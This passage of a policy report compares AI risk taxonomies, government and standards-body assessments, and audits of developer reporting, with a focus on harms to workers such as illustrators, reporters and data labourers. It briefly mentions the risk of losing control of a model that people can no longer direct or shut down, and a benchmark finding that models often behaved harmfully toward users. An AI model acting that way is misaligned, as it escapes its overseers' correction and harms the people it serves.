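| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 6% |
| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 44% | 4% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% |
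| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

Employment ranks seventh of the 24 subdomains by share of documents that mention it, and creative work ranks sixteenth. Both belong to the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, which also covers concentrated power, competition between AI developers and weak governance. About 77 percent of the documents mention something in this domain, and it contains 19 percent of the risks, but the two subdomains on work account for only about six of those 19 percentage points. Slattery and colleagues hope their review will discourage people from writing new lists that duplicate the harms in this domain. However, the 77 percent figure applies to the whole domain, so it does not show that researchers have covered work that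 thoroughly.

The number of entries is also a poor guide to importance. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, have more entries than creative work, although far fewer documents mention them. Some entries repeat because three of the 74 documents are successive lists by Weidinger and colleagues, which the team counted separately. The total of 1,725 therefore counts labelled items, some of which are broad headings such as "privacy risks". The database does not record how likely or severe any risk is.

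The coding can also hide harm to workers. Shelby and colleagues give examples of harm to job applicants, video creators and artists, but the Repository's coverage table shows nothing in their paper on employment or creative work. Each risk could go in only one subdomain, so the coders probably filed these harms under discrimination or unfair distribution of benefits. The figures of 44 and 32 percent are therefore probably too low.

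A separate classification by cause, which recorded whether each source blamed a risk on people or on the AI system, is more informative about work. The sources blamed the system for false information in 87 percent of cases. For inequality and employment quality, they blamed the system in 33 percent of cases and human decisions in 46 percent. The reporter with ten drafts to check fits the second pattern because her publisher decided how many stories she should handle. The coders also recorded timing and found that only 13 percent of all risks arise before release, which is when the newspaper's distant contractor did his sorting.

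### What the Repository takes from Weidinger's list

Slattery's team developed the 24 subdomains by revising the 2022 version of Weidinger's list. They used best-fit framework synthesis, a method in which researchers sort their material with an existing scheme and revise the scheme where the material doesn't fit. They chose Weidinger's list because it was among the most cited, had categories that many other lists shared, and had gone through several revisions. One researcher sorted 100 risks and revised the scheme with a colleague, repeated the process with another 100, and then sorted the remaining 577. The team acknowledges that a starting scheme becomes a "lens" through which researchers see everything else.

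The Repository's first six domains are Weidinger's six areas with slightly different names. The Repository's team added a seventh on the safety and failures of AI systems. The team coded Weidinger's 2022 list as covering 13 of the 24 subdomains. None of the 11 missing subdomains is mainly about work. Six are in the new domain, and the other five are security flaws, pollution of the information ecosystem, loss of human autonomy, competition between developers, and governance failure.

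After the team had merged 74 documents, the list still had two entries on work, and they had changed little. "Increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality" became "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality", so one entry still covers income gaps, job losses and working conditions. "Undermining creative economies" became "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", which is broader because it includes coding and invention.

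The method makes this outcome likely. Researchers add a subdomain when they find risks that don't fit the old scheme, and almost any complaint about a job fits under "employment quality". They can also split an entry that has become too broad. In the last round of revisions, the team separated AI systems that pursue their own goals from systems with dangerous capabilities, but did not split the entry on jobs and inequality.

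The workshops' main contribution is hard to see in the Repository for the same reason. The coders found nine subdomains in Solaiman's paper, and Weidinger's 2022 list already covers all of them except loss of human autonomy, so that is the only subdomain the thirty experts added to that list. The Repository's longer description of employment quality also draws on Solaiman's paper when it mentions refugees, prisoners and people on low incomes who do exploitative piecework for AI companies. The 24 labels alone don't show that the Repository includes these data workers.

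Weidinger had less influence on how much attention each subject gets, because those proportions come from the 74 documents. About 26 percent of the risks are in the domain that Weidinger and colleagues did not include. The share for work is therefore small partly because the field pays it little attention, though the coding rules reduce it further.

### Individual, social and biospheric impacts

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) classifies the harms of foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The researchers, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, started from eight papers, including Weidinger's and Shelby's, then followed citations and searched five databases to arrive at 167 papers. They grouped the harms into 14 categories and recorded whether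 each paper's concerns were about individuals, society or the biosphere, which includes ecosystems, animals and the planet as a whole.

A harm can appear at several levels. Mining metals for computer hardware, for example, injures miners, disrupts nearby communities and damages the environment. The Repository's coders would have had to choose one subdomain for such a case, whereas an assessor using three levels can consider all of these harms together.

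The levels don't separate out harms that come through people's work, however. An illustrator's lost income is an individual harm and the decline of her trade is a social one, but neither label shows that the harm came through her job. Work isn't one of the 14 categories either. Copyright comes under legal violations, and effects on the labour market come under "systemic social and economic risks", where the researchers cite 12 of the 167 papers, compared with 71 that discuss bias.

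Domínguez Hernández and colleagues cite only one paper, by Solaiman and colleagues, for the poor working conditions of data workers and content moderators. This shows how unusual the workshops' addition was among academic papers. It is weaker evidence of what was known elsewhere, because the database search excluded reports from outside academic publishing, and journalists had already investigated moderators' conditions.

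The researchers also question attempts to weigh total benefits against total harms, because adding them up would favour whatever is easiest to count. A slight but lasting harm to the planet may affect billions of people and be almost impossible to measure, while a severe harm to one person may be easy to document.

### Lists as a menu for developers

Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, extend this objection to lists of impacts in general. They first point out that researchers make separate lists for language models, image generators and speech generators. This suggests that the technology is the main cause of harm and that its developers should deal with it. Lists for different social settings, such as schools or newsrooms, would suggest otherwise.

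A list that tries to be exhaustive also places very different things side by side. Berman and colleagues take three examples from Solaiman's categories: trust in media and information, community erasure, and intellectual property and ownership. Listing these impacts together makes them look like separate items that can be compared and traded against each other. Developers usually use the list, so they end up deciding which impacts to address.

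Berman and colleagues use Indigenous languages as an example of the problem. A developer who finds that a model works badly in Māori may want to collect more Māori text, which would improve the score for equal performance. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their language data and passing on their knowledge than about access to language technology. There is no common unit for weighing the two aims, and Berman and colleagues argue that the communities should lead the decision.

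The newspaper could face a similar trade-off. Suppose the AI company reduces errors by advising customers to have a reporter check every sentence. This improves the company's record on misinformation but makes the reporter's working day worse. If the company assesses these effects separately, it may report progress on misinformation without ever learning how the change affected the reporter.

The objection applies more to some lists than to others. Solaiman's group warns that social impact cannot be fully measured and depends on context. Slattery's team recommends its 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and suggests that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. The team concedes that the database doesn't capture interactions between risks. The Repository doesn't rank the risks either, so a company using the checklist would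 have to set its own priorities, which is what worries Berman and colleagues.

They would rather start with governance, meaning arrangements that let affected people deliberate and hold developers to account. They leave the practical details for later. They accept that lists help developers find a broad range of impacts and identify the people concerned, and that lists can be useful once such arrangements exist.

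The best reply to their objection builds on that concession. People cannot discuss an impact nobody has mentioned, and a shared list makes omissions visible. When the Repository was first released, Slattery said scattered research could leave decision-makers with "collective blind spots". His team has since found that a typical document covers eight of the 24 subdomains and that none covers them all. Without a common list, a union trying to show that a company's framework ignored employment would first have to argue about what a complete framework contains. A residents' panel at the newspaper would also need some way to learn that the contractor exists.

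The same reply applies when the shared list itself has gaps. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a list of harms from Reddit posts without consulting existing lists, then compared it with the MIT taxonomy. The new list included several harms that the researchers could not find in the taxonomy, such as algorithmic disparities affecting gig workers, products that use people's data for training without consent, and extra work for employees whose employer adopts AI too early. Some MIT topics, in turn, came up too rarely on Reddit to get their own category.

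If Slattery's team merged the Reddit list into the Repository, its coders could file the extra work under "employment quality", as they did with data work. This would add an entry to the database without changing the 24 labels.

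## Assessments set out by governments and standards bodies

Governments can make an assessment compulsory, and standards bodies write procedures that many organisations adopt. The impacts these institutions choose therefore have more influence than those in researchers' lists, which companies can ignore. Five texts are relevant to generative AI: a US risk profile, an EU code of practice, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, an international standard and a method from the Council of Europe. None of them requires assessors to consult the people affected, and the two that name specific risks leave out employment.

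### NIST's twelve risks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that develops measurements and standards. In July 2024 it published its Generative AI Profile, which has the number AI 600-1. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), to give the profile its main title, applies the agency's general guidance on AI risk to systems that generate text, pictures and other content. Nobody has to follow it. The profile lists twelve risks:

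1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation, meaning false content that a system presents confidently
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. loss of data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias, and output that is too uniform
7. "human-AI configuration", which covers poor interactions between people and systems, such as relying on a system too much
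8. damage to information integrity, including disinformation
9. weaker information security
10. breaches of intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. problems in the value chain, such as data or software from suppliers that nobody has checked

None of the twelve items on NIST's list concerns employment. NIST mentions labour markets and creative economies before the list, as examples of effects at the "ecosystem level", beyond any single system or organisation. It adds in a footnote that many studies had projected AI's effect on the workforce but fewer had examined generative AI.

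NIST says it included only risks for which evidence already existed. That might justify leaving out job losses in 2024, but the agency did not apply the rule evenly, because it included weapons on thin evidence. Its entry on weapons opens with what generative AI may make possible in the future, and cites research in which language models gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. NIST probably treated the two subjects differently because of severity, since it defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be.

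The consultation behind the profile may also have played a part. NIST ran an open online working group but limited it to four subjects: governance, pre-release testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where content came from). Most of the profile's suggested actions follow from those four. An employer's production targets could come under governance, but none of the four subjects would prompt a participant to raise them.

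### Workers in NIST's suggested actions

After the list, NIST suggests actions for managing the risks, and some of these do cover workers. One is to assess harm to the health and wellbeing of people who see explicit or violent material while training or maintaining a system. Another is to check suppliers' labour practices, which NIST lists in the same line as malware and corrupted data. A newspaper following these suggestions would have to ask about the contractor who sorted violent pictures.

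The NIST profile covers the reporter with ten drafts to check less well. It treats her mainly as a possible source of error, because people who use a generator may trust its output too much. NIST recommends involving users and operators in testing, so she might get to comment on how well the tool works. But the profile gives the newspaper no reason to record how many drafts she had to check when she missed a mistake. The profile treats the illustrator as a copyright owner. It covers the copying of protected work and mentions the debate over imitating a person's likeness or voice, but it does not address lost commissions.

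The profile suggests consulting people through focus groups, surveys, small user studies or field tests, and advises organisations to obtain participants' consent and follow good practice on paying them. One action is to find out which groups a system might affect by talking directly to the communities concerned. However, NIST links that action only to bias and environmental harm, so an organisation worried about neither could skip it. The general framework is looser still, recommending that organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which leaves the decision to the organisation.

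The profile's future is uncertain. NIST wrote it under an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The agency is now revising the general framework that the profile builds on. According to a notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction concerns the general framework, but three of the profile's twelve risks overlap with those subjects. If NIST revises the profile in the same way, the profile will cover less of AI's societal impact and will still have no entry for employment.

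### The EU's code for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives those companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission released the Code's three chapters on 10 July 2025.

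The chapter on safety and security contains the risk assessment. It applies only to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. A newspaper that buys a generator has no duties under the chapter. The independent experts who led the drafting wrote, in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about five to 15 companies would have these duties.

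Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter gives examples they must draw on, including the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power and economic security. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely from one company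 to the next.

A company could put job losses on its first list under "economic security", the heading that most obviously covers effects on work, but many of them would then fail the test of being specific to advanced models. If an older, cheaper generator can already produce a newspaper's illustrations, the illustrator's job loss does not depend on the latest model. A new model that could suddenly replace large numbers of programmers would have a better chance of passing.

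Lack of data is less of an obstacle under the Code than it was for NIST. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can yet assess fully, and its signatories recognise that they should consider current rates of adoption. A company therefore could not dismiss a threat to employment merely because few studies exist.

It might still do little to help the people concerned. The chapter's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse certain requests and restricting access. A company could delay a model that threatened many jobs at once, but none of these measures would change how many stories a publisher expects per shift.

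The chapter advises consultation but does not require it. Its list of ways a company can gather information about a risk includes interviews with members of the public, surveys and community consultations, but also web searches and literature reviews. Regular dialogue with affected people is likewise one of several examples of what a company can do after release.

Another chapter covers creators' rights. Signatories commit separately to having a copyright policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page. These commitments may help an illustrator whose drawings a company wants for training, but they don't add her lost commissions to the risk assessment.

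### Rights assessments under Article 27

Article 27 of the AI Act introduces the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) examines how its use of a particular system could affect people's basic rights, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination. Unlike NIST's profile and the Code, Article 27 is binding law.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the Commission's online copy of the provision, limits the assessment duty to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk because of their purpose. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the areas concerned. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess nearly all such systems, with an exception for critical infrastructure.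 Other private companies must do so only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set terms for life and health insurance.

The newspaper's generator falls outside these rules because drafting match reports is not a high-risk use. If the publisher also bought software to rank job applicants or monitor its reporters, that would be a high-risk use, but a private newspaper would still not have to carry out the assessment. A city council using the same software would have to do one. Most private employers are therefore exempt from the one binding assessment that could examine AI's effects on their staff.

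A deployer that does have the duty must describe six things:

- the work in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

There is no fixed list of impacts. A council that uses software to evaluate its staff would have to name the staff as an affected group and describe the risks to them, but it could choose whether to include heavier workloads or cover only discrimination and privacy.

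The article does not require the council to ask them. The only encouragement to do so is in recital 96, part of the Act's introduction, which helps to interpret the law but creates no duties. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, especially in the public sector. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but not to ask them what they expect to go wrong.

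After the assessment, the deployer reports the results to a public authority on a standard form. *Article 27* also allows the deployer to rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the system's supplier, if it updates any information that has changed. This saves work, but a council that reuses another council's assessment could end up relying on what that council believed about its own staff.

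### Participation in Mantelero's method

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a more detailed method. Alessandro Mantelero prepared this note in May 2026 at the Commission's request, for researchers who apply for EU funding and the experts who review the ethics of their projects. Its method is meant to be consistent with the AI Act, but the note is not official EU guidance, and deployers have no duty to follow it.

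Mantelero separates the question of whether an AI system respects the rights of the people it affects from the question of whether it fits the ethical values of the groups among whom it will be used. An assessor can partly answer the first from legal texts, but can hardly answer the second without speaking to those groups. Mantelero therefore includes participation in the method, while the Act mentions it only in a recital.

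His method has two stages, and the council's staff could contribute to both. In the first stage, planning, scoping and risk identification, they could point out harms that managers had not considered, such as software that lowers an employee's score for taking on difficult cases. In the second, risk analysis and management, they could judge whether a proposed remedy would work. For example, a right to appeal against a score is of little use if appealing takes more time than the employee can spare. If the council consulted staff only at the second stage, it would already have decided which harms to discuss.

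### When Article 27 takes effect

No deployer has to carry out an Article 27 assessment yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the rules for these high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Public bodies carry most of the duty under Article 27, so some of the most important assessments could be more than three years away.

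European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, opposed the amendment. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the new timetable rewards companies for selling systems before the deadline. EDRi welcomes the survival of the rights assessment, which industry had wanted to remove or replace. But it worries about a change to Article 27 that lets deployers writing the assessment refer to, or copy from, a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data.

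EDRi accepts that this can avoid duplication, but worries that deployers will treat the privacy assessment as sufficient, even though most organisations concentrate on data security when they carry one out. Some harms don't come from personal data. If a council's software doubles the number of cases a clerk must handle each day, an assessor could find that the software stores her data correctly and never ask about the caseload.

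### ISO/IEC 42005 and HUDERIA

Two other texts focus on procedure. ISO/IEC 42005, which two international standards bodies published in 2025, is voluntary guidance on how an organisation can assess an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society. Assessors following it identify the people and organisations with an interest in the system, then document foreseeable benefits and harms. It accompanies ISO/IEC 42001, an earlier standard for managing AI within an organisation. Bogucka and colleagues summarise ISO/IEC 42001 as requiring organisations to consider effects on human rights, people's legal position and their life opportunities. An assessor could easily read "life opportunities" to include a career.

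HUDERIA is a method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance to accompany the Council's treaty on AI. One of HUDERIA's four parts is a process for identifying stakeholders and deciding how to involve them.

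A procedure of this kind can find harms that a fixed list would miss, but the result depends on which people the assessor counts as stakeholders. If the newspaper counted only its readers and employees, it could complete every step without hearing from a freelance illustrator, and its records might not reveal the omission. Bogucka and colleagues found that organisations documenting how they designed an assessment template typically mention that they consulted people, but give little detail about who those people were or what difference they made.

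### The five texts compared

| Text | Force in December 2026 | Consumer impacts named | Societal impacts named | Occupational impacts named | Consultation of affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST profile | Voluntary | False content, privacy, over-reliance | Bias, disinformation, environment, weapons | None of the twelve risks; some actions concern data workers | Advised |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | None specified; "economic security" is an example to consider | Advised |
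| Article 27 | Binding, but applies from 2 December 2027 | No fixed list; harm to affected people | No fixed list; harm to affected groups | No fixed list; depends on the groups identified | Absent from the article; a recital suggests it |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | Effects on individuals | Effects on groups and society | Depends on the stakeholders identified | Advised |
| HUDERIA | Non-binding | Effects on human rights | Effects on democracy and the rule of law | Through rights that apply at work | Advised |

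Under the last three texts, an assessor could record almost any harm to a worker. Their weakness is that an assessor who didn't think to do so would still have followed the text. The occupational column does not show that any text in the table forbids assessors to examine work.

### Why lost income can drop out

Losing a client usually does not violate a person's rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to choose an occupation, fair working conditions, intellectual property and employees' security against unjustified dismissal, but it does not entitle anyone to keep a customer. A newspaper that stops commissioning an illustrator and uses generated pictures instead has not dismissed an employee, and if the pictures copy none of her drawings, it may not have infringed her copyright. Even if her income has halved, an assessor looking for rights violations could find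 none.

The reporter has a somewhat stronger claim, because a workload that made her ill could violate her right to healthy working conditions. But pressure to approve drafts she has not properly checked might not violate any right, even if she regards it as the worst part of her job.

A text about severe risk misses lost income for a different reason. It focuses on large events that investigators could trace to one model, such as a cyberattack. People tend to lose income in small amounts, as thousands of customers each commission a little less work and use several companies' models instead. The total may be large, but no single developer's assessment would necessarily include it.

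There are still good reasons to keep an assessment narrow. A developer can test whether its model helps with a cyberattack, and a regulator can check the test, but neither can observe the budgets of every publisher that might use the model. Regulators also have few staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and urged it to apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models. If assessments also covered the whole labour market, the unit's staff would have less time for those risks.

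Lost income is also not always an injustice. Cheap illustrations might keep a small newspaper in business, and illustrators have always lost some work to competitors. Parliaments, courts and unions already argue over how to share such gains and losses, and they have a better claim to settle this than a safety regulator. Rights also have an advantage here because they protect people whose harm would be hidden in a total of harms and benefits, such as the misquoted councillor, who has a complaint however many readers enjoy the extra coverage.

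These arguments are strongest for the EU Code, which is for developers. They are weaker for Article 27 and for employers who use NIST's profile, because an employer knows its own quotas and budgets. They also depend on some other law covering whatever the assessment leaves out. Employment law often doesn't protect freelancers, and copyright doesn't protect a style, so the illustrator can be left without protection from either. EDRi sees a similar gap in the 2026 amendment, which moved AI in industrial machinery largely out of the Act's high-risk rules and into separate machinery legislation. That legislation deals with product safety, but EDRi believes it was not designed to cover risks such as the monitoring of workers.

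An organisation that uses a system could fill part of the gap with little extra work. NIST already suggests assessing how generated content might affect different social, economic and cultural groups, although it links this action only to bias. A newspaper could apply this to its freelancers by estimating how many commissions it will cut and asking them what they would do after losing that work.

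## Which impacts developers and outside evaluators report

Once a framework names an impact, someone still has to test for it and publish the result. Reuel and colleagues note that organisations commonly rely on the results that come with a model. A newspaper choosing a generator, for example, will probably run few tests of its own. Evaluations by the model's developer are called first-party, and all others third-party.

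### Three layers of evaluation

Testing a model on its own can show that it makes false statements, but not whether anyone believes them. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, therefore divide evaluation into three layers:

- Capability evaluations examine the system itself, including its output and training data.
- Human interaction evaluations examine what happens to people who use the system or see its output.
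- Systemic impact evaluations examine effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

For misinformation, an evaluator at the first layer counts a model's factual errors. At the second layer, researchers run experiments to see whether people believe the errors. At the third layer, they study public trust in shared media, which also depends on factors like whether a country has fact-checkers. Evaluators can work on the three layers in any order or all at once.

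All 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Laura Weidinger also led the two earlier lists of language-model risks. The new framework can cover people whom those lists neglected. Effects on the labour market and the creative economy fall under the systemic layer, so an evaluator could study the illustrator's lost commissions there. That layer also covers small systems. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of an AI system's effect on patients' care in a clinic, and a researcher could study a newsroom in the same way. They also suggest surveying or interviewing data workers, whom the 2021 list left out, about their exposure to harmful output.

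### What researchers had tested by October 2023

The DeepMind team then collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of as of 10 October 2023. They included only evaluations that somebody had already applied to a generative system, and they found three gaps.

First, researchers had published few or no evaluations for several kinds of harm, with socioeconomic and environmental harm among the least covered. Even the better-studied areas were covered narrowly. Of the 83 evaluations the team found of how systems represent social groups, 17 percent dealt with binary gender and occupation, for example whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Few covered age, disability, religion or social class.

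The second gap was in evaluating context, since most evaluations were at the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues think developers contributed to this gap, because the evaluations developers publish with new models mostly concern capabilities.

The third gap was in evaluations of systems that produce something other than text. Three-quarters of all the evaluations assessed text, including 60 of the 83 on representation. The team found only four evaluations of audio and none of video. This is partly because text generators came into wide use first and researchers studied what people were using.

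The survey is now three years old, and the team did not claim to have found every evaluation. Still, it shows that listing risks does little by itself to get them evaluated. DeepMind researchers named job quality and creative economies as risks in 2021, but two years later their colleagues found few evaluations in that whole area.

### How Reuel and colleagues scored reports

Developers may never use a good test that researchers have, or may use it without publishing the results. Reuel and colleagues therefore audited what had been made public, and presented the audit at a machine learning conference in 2026. Between July and October 2025, they collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model, along with 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 contained only third-party results, 17 contained only first-party results, and 20 contained both.

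They scored each report on seven categories, which they took from the base-system half of Solaiman's list. The scale measures detail:

- 0 means the report contains nothing on the category.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- 2 means a concrete result with little explanation, such as a score on a named test.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand how the evaluator got the result and what it means.

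Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research did the scoring. Two of them independently scored each of 390 items and gave the same score in 85 percent of cases, so the scale seems fairly reliable. However, it does not measure the quality of a test, so a developer who carefully describes a badly designed one still gets a 3.

The table shows how many release reports had nothing on each category and how many third-party evaluations the team found. A third-party source that tested several models counts several times.

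| Category | Release reports with nothing | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

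First-party reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party reports 2.64. The researchers also compared the two using a statistical model that adjusted for the year, the type of organisation and whether the developer had released the model openly. First-party reports had much lower odds of getting a higher score in every category except labour, where there was nothing to compare. The odds were about nine times lower for financial costs and about a hundred times lower for unequal performance.

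These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference. A developer who publishes nothing about privacy gets a zero for privacy, whereas an outside researcher who publishes nothing about it does not appear in the data. The third-party average therefore covers only people who chose to study a subject, while the first-party average also includes developers who did not. The percentages in the table avoid this problem. In each of the seven categories, at least half of the release reports contained no information a buyer could use.

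Some developers published more later. OpenAI published its first fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model. Reuel and colleagues point out that customers may already have chosen a model by then.

### The missing data workers

Only 15 of the 186 release reports, or 8.06 percent, mentioned the people who label data or review harmful content. Those 15 scored about 1.5 on average, halfway between a vague mention and a concrete result.

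Outside evaluators had published nothing on this category that met the audit's criteria. They can measure how often a model produces insults by sending it thousands of requests, but to learn what a contractor earned, they need the company's records or the workers' own accounts. The audit team also accepted only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, which rank models by test results, as third-party evidence, so a newspaper investigation of moderators' pay would not have qualified.

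Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps in reporting partly to a lack of reliable methods. This explanation is less convincing for labour than for privacy. Privacy evaluators have to work out what a model might reveal about its training data, but a company can publish how many people it hired, in which countries and at what pay without a new scientific method. The researchers' own appendix also lists three established sets of standards for this kind of work, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute.

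### Less detail on energy and bias

Developers report less about environmental costs than they did in 2022. The four models released in the third quarter of that year averaged 2.25 for environmental costs. A year later, the average for 12 models was 0.5. It partly recovered in late 2024, then fell to 0.18 for 11 models in the third quarter of 2025.

The trend is less clear for bias. The average fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. That last quarter included only 11 models, so a few detailed reports could account for much of the rise.

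A falling average can also mean that new companies with poor reporting have entered the market. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing each company with its own past, and still found declines. Meta, for example, reported detailed bias results for its early language models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent one. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

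Environmental reporting also differed by type of organisation. University projects averaged 1.5, non-profits 1.33 and companies 0.59. Several companies measured their energy use in earlier years, so difficulty alone cannot explain the low company average in this category.

### The developers' reasons

In September and October 2025, the team interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models or work on their governance. Five worked for companies and two for non-profits. The paper describes the group as representatives of model developers, but it also included two people from universities and one from a civil society organisation.

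One company employee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or "if regulation forces us". The same person said their company played down bias because of the political climate. Another said companies stay silent about the environment, a "touchy subject", to avoid looking bad.

Sensitive content gets more attention for commercial reasons as well. A university researcher said that companies see toxic output as a risk to their reputation and unequal performance as less likely to embarrass them. A company employee added that sensitive content is easier to define and measure once the evaluator has settled on a particular culture. Others mentioned a lack of staff, good tests and information from suppliers. For instance, some cloud providers will not tell developers where their data centres are, which makes the environmental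 impact hard to estimate.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. The team found interviewees through its professional contacts and people those contacts recommended. The interviewers also showed them graphs of the reporting trends before asking what had caused the trends, so their answers don't independently confirm the decline.

If commercial interest does decide what developers publish, they have less reason to report impacts on work than false answers. A false medical answer can end up in a news story that names the model. An illustrator who loses work at a newspaper to an image generator will more likely blame the newspaper, which bought the generator because it was cheaper than commissioning her.

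### Creative work is outside the audit

In the audit's 8 percent figure, "labour" means the work of preparing data and moderating content. It does not include the work of people whose jobs the finished model changes.

Reuel and colleagues left out the half of Solaiman's list that covers labour and creativity, because they wanted categories within a developer's control. This let them compare 186 reports, but it means the audit cannot show how often anyone assesses creators' livelihoods. The true figure could be higher or lower than 8 percent.

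The audit covers the illustrator in a limited way, as a possible copyright owner. The researchers treated the unauthorised reproduction of copyrighted material as part of privacy and used "copyright" as a search term for that category. They would count a test that finds copies of her drawings in a model's output, but not a study of her income.

The audit also found gaps among developers of image generators. Across eight releases, Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, scored 1.5 for environmental costs, 0.25 for privacy, and zero for both bias and data labour.

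### ImpactBench and the person in the conversation

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that lets evaluators compare models. It tests whether a model's behaviour helps or harms the person using it. Researchers led by the MIT Media Lab and partner institutions released the benchmark in October 2026.

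The team developed 809 metrics from specialists' ideas and 26 existing benchmarks. Each metric describes a behaviour that an observer could recognise in a conversation and labels it beneficial or harmful. Guiding a student towards their own solution, for example, is beneficial. The team then simulated conversations between models and users of different ages and backgrounds, and a language model judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

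The team tested ten models in 48,540 conversations, an average of six conversations per metric for each model. The models showed beneficial behaviour in 68.7 percent of the evaluations designed to look for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1 percent. They did worst on learning and skills, where those rates were 45.9 and 16.3 percent. They did comparatively well on privacy, creativity and emotional support.

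The models differed more in avoiding harm, where the best and worst were 38.6 points apart, than in being helpful, where the gap was 15.9 points. Their rankings also changed with the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each benchmark. Buyers therefore have reason to be wary of the overall letter grade on the "AI Nutrition Label" the project gives each model.

The team checked the automated judge by comparing a sample of its decisions with those of human experts. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 percent of cases, which is respectable but still leaves disagreement in one case in six. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667. Chance alone would have produced about 50 percent agreement, and the judge covered two-thirds of the remaining distance to perfect agreement.

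### What ImpactBench can measure about work

In ImpactBench, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues measure how models behave towards simulated users. It therefore doesn't measure impact in the sense that Weidinger's second and third layers require. The team chose its metrics partly because other studies link such behaviour to real effects on people, so the results are useful warnings. Finding out whether a particular model weakens anyone's skills, such as a student's ability to write an essay, would still require following real users over time.

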